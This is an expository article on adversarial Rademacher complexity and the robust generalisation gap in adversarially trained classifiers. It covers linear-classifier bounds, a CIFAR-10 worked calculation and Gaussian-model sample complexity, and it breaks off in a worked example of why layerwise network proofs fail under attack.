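# Adversarial Rademacher Complexity and Robust Generalisation in Overparameterised Networks

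## The robust generalisation gap and how Rademacher complexity bounds it

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. In image recognition, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked versions of its training examples. The trained network often does well on those examples but much worse on attacked versions of new ones. Statistical learning theory, which studies how performance on a sample carries over to new data, has several tools for bounding this kind of gap. One of the most used is Rademacher complexity, which researchers extended to attacked data in 2018. Bounding the gap is harder for modern networks because they usually have far more parameters than training examples, and classical theory gives no guarantee for such models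 even without attacks.

A large gap between robust accuracy on training and test images prompted this theory. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its usual modern form and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reported that a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) trained this way reaches about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported the same gap in a wide ResNet, along with two observations that narrow down the cause. The network still classified about 87% of unattacked test images correctly,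 so the failure was mostly one of robustness. And on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same training gave around 90% robust accuracy with little difference between training and test. Later methods have shrunk the CIFAR-10 gap to about 20 points, with roughly 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

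### Attacks, robust loss and the gap

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with $d$ coordinates, $y$ its label, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ a loss between 0 and $C$. A norm-bounded attack of radius $\varepsilon$ replaces $x$ by whichever $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$ makes the loss largest. With $p=\infty$ the attacker may move every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$; the CIFAR-10 experiments allowed 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With $p=2$ the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spend it on a few pixels. The robust loss is the loss after the attack,

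$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The average of the robust loss over the data distribution is the robust population risk $\tilde R(f)$, and its average over the $n$ training examples is the robust training risk $\tilde R_n(f)$. The robust generalisation gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\tilde R(f)$ is the robust error, which is the probability that $f$ misclassifies a randomly drawn example under at least one allowed perturbation.

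Adversarial training chooses the weights to minimise $\tilde R_n(f)$. For a neural network, the inner maximum can't be computed exactly with a reasonable amount of computation, so practitioners approximate it, usually by projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point within the allowed radius, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside the radius if the step went outside, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps in training on CIFAR-10. To test the approximation, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the approximation is good, though it cannot rule out an isolated worse point that gradient-based attacks never reach. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack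 and 45.8% against a twenty-step one.

Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the true ones. A measured gap is the difference between two such estimates, so it could be too large or too small. The theorems below concern the exact maximum.

### Rademacher complexity, computed by hand

Take a class $\mathcal H$ of functions $h$, here the losses of all the classifiers under consideration, and a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of input-label pairs. Attach to each point an independent fair coin flip $\sigma_i=\pm1$. The Rademacher complexity of the class on that sample is

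$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(z_i)\right].$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can correlate with noise when a new function can be chosen for each noise pattern. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a slightly different definition, with $2/n$ in front and an absolute value around the sum, so constants in older papers need converting.

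A small example of the formula has two points on a line, $x_1=0$ with label 0 and $x_2=1$ with label 1. The classifiers are thresholds that predict 1 exactly when $x\ge a$. A threshold at or below 0 misclassifies the first point, a threshold above 1 misclassifies the second, and any threshold in between classifies both correctly. The class therefore produces three loss vectors, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. For each of the four sign patterns, the supremum is the largest signed average among these vectors. The last column is for an attack with $\varepsilon=0.6$, explained further down.

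| Signs $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ | Best value, no attack | Best value, $\varepsilon=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(+,+)$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(+,-)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(-,+)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(-,-)$ | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

So the complexity is 3/8. Adding reversed thresholds, which predict 1 when $x<a$, raises it to 1/2, because one of them gets both points wrong and adds the vector $(1,1)$ to the list. Kandasamy's lecture notes in *Statistical Learning Theory* give the same two values for one-sided and two-sided thresholds. For losses between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most 1/2 for any $n$. A class reaches this maximum when it can produce every pattern of mistakes, since it can then assign a loss of 1 to each plus sign and 0 to each minus sign, and on average half the signs are plus.

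### The uniform bound and its robust version

Suppose the $n$ examples are independent draws from the data distribution. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ and $R_n$ are the ordinary population and training risks. (Yin and colleagues print the complexity term with the loss range as an additional factor. The standard proof does not produce it, and it makes no difference for losses between 0 and 1.)

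The proof has two parts. The first, symmetrisation, bounds the average size of the worst gap in the class. It introduces a second sample of $n$ examples to stand in for the population. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the $i$-th example of one with the $i$-th of the other changes nothing on average, and each swap can be decided by a coin flip, written as the sign $\sigma_i$. Splitting the resulting expression into one piece per sample gives two copies of the complexity, hence the factor of 2. The second part shows that the worst gap is very unlikely to be far from its average. This follows from McDiarmid's inequality, because replacing a single example can change the worst gap by at most $C/n$. Using the inequality again to pass from the average complexity to the complexity on the sample at hand brings the constant to 3.

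Nothing in this argument depends on what the functions $h$ look like. They only have to be functions of a single example, with values between 0 and $C$, from a class fixed before the sample arrives. Robust losses meet those conditions. For a given $f$ the maximum over $x'$ depends on $x$ and $y$ alone, and a maximum of numbers between 0 and $C$ is again between 0 and $C$. It may seem suspicious that the attacked inputs depend on the network, and so, after training, on the entire sample. They do, but the sample in the theorem consists of the clean pairs, and the attack is part of the function. Write $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ for the class of robust losses, and the bound becomes

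$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The quantity $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues introduced it at the same time as Khim and Loh, who were working independently.

The standard Rademacher bound also holds for the robust loss, but a useful estimate of the new complexity term requires separate work. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) recounts a related problem in PAC learning, where minimising ordinary training error is nearly optimal but minimising robust training error can fail even when the class contains a classifier with no robust error.

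CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the last term of the bound is about 0.022 at 99% confidence, and the complexity term must cover the rest of the 2018 gap of 0.49. Taking the measured accuracies at face value, and barring a one-in-a-hundred sample, any class fixed in advance that contains such a network must therefore have an adversarial Rademacher complexity of at least 0.23, out of a maximum of 0.5. *Does Order Matter* (2026) uses the same argument for the squared loss, deriving a minimum complexity from a robust gap. No valid bound of this type can be small for that network, but theory can still identify what makes the complexity large and whether some smaller class would have sufficed.

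Up to constants, the Rademacher complexity bounds the worst gap in the class both above and below, and Yin and colleagues cite the lower bound. The complexity is therefore a sharp measure for the class, but the network that training returns may have a much smaller gap than the worst one.

### The gap, the error and the bound are different things

The robust generalisation gap is zero when a classifier fails on every attacked image in both the training and test sets. Xiao and colleagues trained a VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without any attack and then attacked it. Its robust error was 100% on both sets. An adversarially trained VGG-19 had a gap of almost 59 points but was far more robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks predicted one fixed class for every input. With ten classes of similar size, such a network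 is wrong about 90% of the time on any data, so the gap is again close to zero. The complexity term is the same whether or not training collapses like this, because it depends on every network in the class and not only on the one that training returns.

The threshold example separates the same quantities. If the attacker can move each point by up to 0.6, the attack on $x_1$ succeeds when $a\le0.6$, and the attack on $x_2$ succeeds when $a>0.4$. Every threshold therefore misclassifies at least one point under attack, and the robust loss vectors are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The lowest achievable robust training error rises from 0 to 1/2, but the complexity is 3/8 with or without the attack, as the table shows.

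Progress on CIFAR-10 looks different depending on which quantity one follows. Between the early result and the later figures the gap fell from 49 points to 20, while robust test error fell from 53% to 40%. More than half of the improvement in the gap came from fitting the attacked training data less closely. (The opposite can happen within a single training run: robust training error keeps falling while robust test error rises, which is known as robust overfitting.)

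The bound on the robust generalisation gap can be far larger than the gap itself. If errors cannot exceed 1, an upper limit of 1,000 on the gap is true but vacuous, because it rules out no possible value. A network with a larger bound than another does not necessarily have a larger gap.

### Margins and covers

Two devices turn the general inequality into bounds for particular classifiers. The first is to replace the zero-one loss with the ramp loss. A tiny change in the weights can flip a prediction and move the zero-one loss from 0 to 1, so that loss is hard to control through the size of the weights. The ramp loss depends instead on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, and is positive exactly when the prediction is right. At level $\gamma>0$, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin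 grows to $\gamma$, and is 0 for larger margins. It therefore penalises correct predictions with margins below $\gamma$ as well as mistakes. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$ in magnitude, so by the standard contraction lemma, applying it to a class of margins multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most $1/\gamma$.

Under attack, the margin at a point is the smallest margin over all perturbations within the radius. Robust test error is then at most the sum of three terms: the fraction of training points whose margin some attack can push down to $\gamma$ or below, twice the complexity of the robust ramp losses, and the confidence term. Increasing $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but raises the training term.

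Margins have some connection with robustness even in networks that weren't trained to be robust. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, which flipped 5.86% of the labels, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

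The second device, a cover, approximates the infinite class by a finite set of functions. In a cover at scale $\zeta$, every member of the class lies within $\zeta$ of some function in the set, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. The covering number $\mathcal N(\zeta)$ is the size of the smallest such set. Roughly, it counts the functions in the class when differences below $\zeta$ are ignored. Finite sets are easy to handle because, by Massart's lemma, $N$ functions with values between −1 and 1 have complexity at most $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$.

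A single scale wastes something, since a coarse cover leaves a large error and a fine one is enormous. Dudley's integral combines all the scales, approximating each function first crudely and then by ever smaller corrections, and paying for each correction in proportion to its size. For losses between 0 and 1, and a class that includes the zero function, the version that Bartlett and colleagues prove becomes, in the distance used here,

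$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta\right).$$

### Why more parameters than data need not be fatal

A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training set. Researchers measure this by the ratio $P/n$ of parameters to examples or by the layer width $m$, or they let the width go to infinity. The choice affects what a result means.

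Covering a bounded region of $P$-dimensional weight space at scale $\zeta$ takes on the order of $(1/\zeta)^P$ points, so $\log\mathcal N(\zeta)$ grows like $P\log(1/\zeta)$, and Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{P/n}$. This parameter-counting bound is vacuous once $P$ exceeds $n$. Counting the labellings that a class can produce, as the older theory of VC dimension does, does not help either. Standard networks can fit arbitrary labels on their training images, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that the count for such a class is the same as for the class of all possible functions.

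Bounding the weight norm can limit Rademacher complexity regardless of the number of parameters, as the linear case shows. Consider functions $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2\le W$ and clean inputs with $\|x\|_2\le B$. For any signs $\sigma_i$, the $w$ that maximises $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i$ points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so the complexity is $\frac Wn\,\mathbb E\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|_2$. Random signs make most of the sum cancel, so its average length is at most $B\sqrt n$ and the complexity is at most $WB/\sqrt n$. With $W=1$, $B=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.1, whether $w$ has a hundred coordinates or a hundred million. Extra parameters add directions, but the norm limit prevents $w$ from having large components in many of them at once.

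For deep networks without an attacker, Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind. Its main factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by $\gamma\sqrt n$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. Width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm. When they trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with true and then with random labels, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the difference between test and training error, while the plain $\ell_2$ norm of the weights did not.

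The qualification "in principle" is needed because the bound also contains a correction factor built from other norms of the same matrices. Xiao and colleagues note that this factor can lie anywhere between $L^{3/2}$ and $L^{3/2}m$ for a network of depth $L$, so the bound can still depend on width if wider networks end up with larger norms. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can also introduce a dependence on $d$, even in the linear calculation.

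## How attack radius and input dimension enter: linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a simple formula, so we can trace exactly how $\varepsilon$ and $d$ enter the complexity. The labels are $y=\pm1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, so its margin on an example is $y\,w\cdot x$. The weights satisfy $\|w\|_r\le W$, where $r$ need not equal the exponent $p$ of the attack.

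### The attack subtracts a norm of the weights

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$ and wants that number to be as negative as possible. By Hölder's inequality it can't fall below $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$, where the dual exponent $p^*$ satisfies $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and some allowed $\delta$ always reaches this value. Hence

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

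Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, and moving coordinate $j$ reduces the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation is parallel to $w$. An $\ell_1$ attacker applies the whole perturbation to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. For $w=(0.6,-0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the margin falls by 0.14 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.10 under the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.08 under the $\ell_1$ attack.

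The reduction in margin depends on the weights but not on the example, so the class of robust margins is the ordinary class with a norm penalty subtracted. Yin and colleagues derived this for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and Khim and Loh (2019) derived it for every $p$ in concurrent work, *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. If the loss decreases as the margin grows, the robust loss is the ordinary loss at the reduced margin. By the contraction lemma, any upper bound on the complexity of the margins then also bounds the complexity of the losses, multiplied by $1/\gamma$ for the ramp loss.

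### From the penalty to the extra complexity

Write $\mathcal F$ for the class of clean margins and $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ for the class of robust margins. Let $u=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ be the signed average of the inputs and $v=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$ the average of the signs. Then

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{\|w\|_r\le W}\bigl(w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}\bigr)\right].$$

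Without the second term this is the clean complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$, since multiplying random signs by fixed labels leaves them random signs.

For an upper bound, maximise the two terms separately. This can only increase the total. The first gives $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$. The second depends on the sign of $v$. When $v$ is positive, a large norm hurts, so the best choice is $w=0$ and the term contributes nothing. When $v$ is negative the penalty turns into a bonus, and the best weights are those with the largest dual norm the class allows, which is $W$ times

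$$D=\sup_{\|w\|_r\le1}\|w\|_{p^*}=\max\bigl(1,\,d^{\,1-1/p-1/r}\bigr).$$

Positive and negative $v$ are equally likely, so the term averages to $\frac12\varepsilon WD\,\mathbb E|v|$, which explains the factor of one half in the sharper constant. The mean square of $v$ is $1/n$, so $\mathbb E|v|$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$.

The lower bound rests on symmetry. Flipping all the signs at once does not change their distribution, so replacing $(u,v)$ by $(-u,-v)$ leaves the complexity the same. So does replacing $w$ by $-w$, because norms ignore the sign. The complexity therefore also equals the expected supremum of $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}$. Average this version with the original, and use the fact that two separate suprema add up to at least the supremum of the sum. The penalties cancel and the clean complexity remains, so the robust complexity cannot be smaller than the clean one. Pairing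 it instead with the expected supremum of $-w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{p^*}$ cancels the data and leaves only the penalty. Khintchine's inequality says that $\mathbb E|v|$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2n}$, and together these steps give

$$\max\left(\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\ \frac{\varepsilon WD}{2\sqrt{2n}}\right)\le\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon WD}{2\sqrt n}.$$

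Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved this theorem in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. The two sides differ by at most a factor of $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.4.

The earlier theorem of Yin and colleagues covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where $D=d^{1-1/r}$. It has the same form, with $\varepsilon Wd^{1-1/r}/\sqrt n$ as the added term in the upper bound and an unspecified constant $c$ in front of the same expression in the lower bound. That added term is twice as large as necessary because they did not account for setting weights to zero. Their proof of the lower bound uses the same step as an equality, which fails whenever the best weights include zeros. The symmetry argument proves the result without that step. Khim and Loh already had the factor of one half in their upper bound but proved no lower bound.

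For weights bounded in $\ell_2$, the added term can also be derived from the length of the attacked input. The clean bound is $WB/\sqrt n$, and an attack can lengthen an input from $B$ to at most $B+\max(1,d^{1/2-1/p})\,\varepsilon$. Substituting this length for $B$ gives the upper bound again, without the factor of one half. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the same length in their bound for deep networks in *Bridging the Gap*. They consider all three linear results valid for the true robust loss and as good as their clean counterparts, but restricted to a single layer, because deeper networks have no comparable formula for the worst attack.

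### When the dimension matters

The factor $D$ measures how large the dual norm can get when the class limits a different norm:

| Attack | Weights limited in $\ell_1$ | Weights limited in $\ell_2$ | Weights limited in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift a linear classifier's output in proportion to the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights. If the weights are limited only to $\ell_2$ norm 1, their $\ell_1$ norm can still reach $\sqrt d$, as it does when every entry equals $1/\sqrt d$. Limiting the $\ell_1$ norm instead removes the dimension from the added term. In general, for an $\ell_p$ attack and weights limited in $\ell_r$, the dimension drops out of that term exactly when $r\le p^*$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend regularising with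 such a norm, and they suggest the dual norm of the attack as a general rule.

The class of weights with $\ell_1$ norm at most 1 is much smaller than the class with $\ell_2$ norm at most 1. If the task needs evenly spread weights with $\ell_2$ norm 1, the $\ell_1$ limit $W$ has to rise to $\sqrt d$ to admit them, and the bound depends on dimension again. An $\ell_1$ limit helps when a classifier that relies on few coordinates can do the task.

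Later work supports the general rule in settings where the error itself can be computed. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs as $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. In that limit, the robust error depends on only three numbers: the overlap between the learned and true weights, the $\ell_2$ norm of the learned weights, and their dual norm. Regularising with the dual norm significantly improved both robustness and accuracy. When data were scarce, the choice of norm mattered more as the attack radius grew.

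Omitting the regulariser still amounts to choosing one, because plain gradient descent behaves like training with a vanishing $\ell_2$ penalty, as Vilucchio and colleagues recall. An $\ell_2$ penalty is the wrong match for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that such implicit biases can significantly affect robustness and can come from the optimisation algorithm or the architecture.

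The same kind of bound holds for $K$ classes, where each class has its own weight vector and the classifier predicts the class with the largest score. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst perturbation reduces the correct class's lead over a rival by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Yin and colleagues bound the robust test error by the sum of three terms: the fraction of training examples whose lead over some rival is at most $\gamma$ after this reduction, a complexity term, and the usual confidence term. The attack adds an amount proportional to $\frac{W K^{3/2}}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon d^{1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}$ to the complexity term.

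Khim and Loh obtain a multi-class bound whose complexity term grows only linearly in $K$. The tradeoff is that their training term lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each class score, which no real attacker can do. They suspect that a proof based on covers could remove the factor of $K$.

### A calculation at the size of CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues read their theorem as evidence that robust generalisation can be hard. Khim and Loh derived nearly the same upper bound but concluded that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error. The disagreement is partly notational, because Khim and Loh bound the dual norm of the weights separately, so any $\sqrt d$ factor becomes part of a constant.

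CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images, each with $32\times32$ pixels in three colours, so $d=3{,}072$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=8/255$ on a two-class linear classifier whose weights have $\ell_2$ norm at most 1, the added term is $\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sqrt n=0.0314\times55.4/223.6=0.0078$ with the constant of Yin and colleagues, or 0.0039 with the sharper one.

The clean term depends on how large the pixel values are. On a scale from 0 to 1, one half is a reasonable round figure for their root-mean-square, which gives an image a length of $0.5\times55.4=27.7$ and makes the clean term at most $27.7/223.6=0.124$. The attack adds about 3% to it. Subtracting the average image first might halve the pixel values, and then the attack would add about 6%.

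For an $\ell_1$ limit the clean bound has a different form. Awasthi and colleagues give it as $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ times the largest root-mean-square value of any single coordinate over the sample. With the same pixel values the results are:

| Limit on the weights | Clean term, at most | Added term, Yin and colleagues | Added term, sharper constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm at most 1 | 0.124 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
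| $\ell_1$ norm at most 1 | 0.0093 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |
| $\ell_1$ norm at most 55.4 | 0.52 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

The last row uses the smallest $\ell_1$ limit that still admits every weight vector from the first row. The added term is then the same as under the $\ell_2$ limit, and the clean term is four times as large. For a classifier that puts equal weight on $k$ of the 3,072 coordinates, the $\ell_1$ bound has a smaller clean term than the $\ell_2$ bound only if $k$ is below about 176. The main benefit of a tight $\ell_1$ limit here would be a smaller clean term. It would also reduce the added term, but that term was already small.

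Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the ratio of the added term to the clean term is $\varepsilon$ divided by twice the root-mean-square pixel value, so it contains neither $d$ nor $n$. When pixel values stay in a fixed range, an input's norm grows with the number of pixels, so the clean term grows like $\sqrt d$ too. Yin and colleagues contrast the $\sqrt d$ in the robust bound with a clean bound that has no explicit dimension. This contrast is correct for inputs of fixed norm, as in their MNIST experiments, which vary the number of pixels.

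At $\gamma=1$, the attack raises the bound on the robust gap by twice 0.0039, which is less than one percentage point. A smaller $\gamma$ increases the clean and attack terms by the same factor. At $\gamma=0.1$, the attack would add eight points, but the clean part of the bound would be about 2.5, which is already vacuous. The multi-class bound of Yin and colleagues is vacuous even at $\gamma=1$. With ten classes of equal size, its clean part is about 7.8, and the attack adds about 0.5. These results don't seem to explain the 49-point gap of the 2018 networks. Because those networks weren't linear, the calculation only rules out the simplest explanation, in which the radius itself increases the complexity while the weights stay the same size.

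The weights probably do not stay the same size. For evenly spread weights of $\ell_2$ norm 1, this attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\sqrt d=1.74$, which is more than the target margin $\gamma=1$. Training then has to find weights with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm or scale all the weights up, and scaling them up by a factor of ten also multiplies the clean term by ten. In this linear setting, the radius acts mostly through the training error and the weight norm that a robust fit requires, both of which the theorem takes as given.

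### The complexity of a class and the needs of a learner

The lower bound applies to the complexity of the margins, and the contraction lemma transfers only upper bounds from margins to losses, so the lower bound does not prove that learning under attack is harder. Suppose an $\ell_2$ attacker has a radius of at least $B$, the largest input length. The margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is at most $\|w\|_2B$, and the attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so no classifier in the class has a positive robust margin on any input. Every robust ramp loss is then 1, so the complexity of the losses and the generalisation gap are both zero, even though the complexity of the margins keeps growing with $\varepsilon$.

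Even a lower bound on the complexity of the losses would apply only to the worst generalisation gap in one class, and a learner may find a predictor with a smaller gap or use a different class. To show that robust learning needs more data, one has to fix a data distribution and prove that every learner fails without the extra data. Schmidt and colleagues did this for a mixture of two Gaussians.

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically of size 1, and $s$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The noise in each coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal when $d$ is large. Even so, a linear classifier with weights $w=yx$, computed from a single training example, reaches 99%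 clean accuracy with high probability. Over $d$ coordinates the signal adds up to $d$, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a term proportional to $s^2\sqrt d$, which is a small fraction of $d$.

This classifier fails under an $\ell_\infty$ attack because its weights have a large dual norm. They consist mainly of noise, so their $\ell_1$ norm is of order $sd$, and the attack subtracts about $\varepsilon sd$ from a margin of about $d$. The attack therefore succeeds once $\varepsilon$ is well above $1/s$, which is of order $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and makes the classifier robust when $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2s^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy with high probability, for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/4$.

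They also prove that no method can do much better. If $\theta$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-1/d)$, almost the same as guessing. Given the training data, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred at some point $\bar z$, and a new negative example follows the same Gaussian centred at $-\bar z$. With few examples, $\bar z$ is small in every coordinate. If no coordinate exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker can shift positive examples by $-\bar z$ and negative ones by $\bar z$, which makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only the training data. The attacker can do this without knowing which classifier the learner chose.

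The Rademacher bound does not reproduce this separation. In the Gaussian model with $\ell_2$-limited weights, inputs have length of order $d^{3/4}$ and a good classifier of norm 1 has margins of order $\sqrt d$. The clean term divided by the margin is of order $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, so the bound requires about $\sqrt d$ examples even without an attacker, although one is enough. The added term, which distinguishes the robust bound from the clean one, contributes only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. This is negligible, even though robust learning provably needs far more data in this model. The bound misses the difference because it overestimates how much data clean learning needs.

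A second model in the same work shows that the amount of data needed for robustness can depend heavily on the class of classifiers. Here $\theta$ is a corner of a hypercube, with every coordinate $+1$ or $-1$, and each input is a copy of $y\theta$ with a little under half of the coordinates flipped in sign. One example again suffices for clean accuracy. A learner restricted to linear classifiers needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ examples to be robust, for radii up to about $d^{-1/4}$. This larger requirement comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, since a learner that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon<1$ and needs only one example to be robust.

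Schmidt and colleagues suspected that rounding of this kind explains why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, is so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Adding a thresholding layer to their networks significantly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, but the experiments tested only particular networks and training methods, so they don't rule out a learner that could become robust using only the images in CIFAR-10.

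## Why ordinary network proofs break under attack, and what surrogate losses bound

ReLU networks, whose hidden units output $\rho(t)=\max(t,0)$, generally have no formula for the worst attack as simple as the one for linear models. The two main existing complexity proofs for networks cannot be applied to the robust loss instead, and both fail for the same reason.

### Two proofs that need fixed inputs

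Consider networks $f(x)=W_L\rho(W_{L-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x))$ with a single output, where the Frobenius norm of $W_j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $M_j$. Layer peeling bounds the complexity of $L$-layer networks by that of networks with one layer fewer. For any signs, the last layer can make the signed average of the outputs at most $M_L$ times the length of the signed average of the hidden vectors. A contraction argument then removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2, so

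$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_L)\le 2M_L\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_{L-1}).$$

Repeating this down to a linear layer gives a bound of order $2^LB\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$ by peeling inside a logarithm, as Xiao and colleagues recount.

Bartlett and colleagues instead build a cover one layer at a time. They first cover the outputs of the first layer on the $n$ training inputs. Each member of that cover is a fixed matrix of inputs to the second layer, so they can cover the second layer's outputs in the same way, and they repeat this up to the last layer. Maurey's sparsification lemma bounds the size of each cover. For a fixed data matrix $X$ of norm $b$ and weights $W$ of norm at most $a$, the logarithm of the covering number of the products $WX$ at scale $\zeta$ is at most about $a^2b^2/\zeta^2$ times a logarithm of the layer's dimensions.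 The number of weights affects this bound only through the logarithm of the dimensions.

Both proofs assume that fixing the earlier layers also fixes the inputs to the next one. An attacker chooses the input after seeing every layer, including the later ones, so the assumption fails. A small example shows how. Take three hidden units, $\rho(x_1)$, $\rho(x_2)$ and $\rho(-x_2)$, and the input $x=(3,0)$ with label $+1$, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1. Two networks share this first layer and differ slightly in the last:

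| Last-layer weights | Clean margin | Worst input | Hidden outputs there | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,-1,\,-1.1)$ | 3 | $(2,-1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ | 0.9 |
| $(1,\,-1.1,\,-1)$ | 3 | $(2,1)$ | $(2,1,0)$ | 0.9 |

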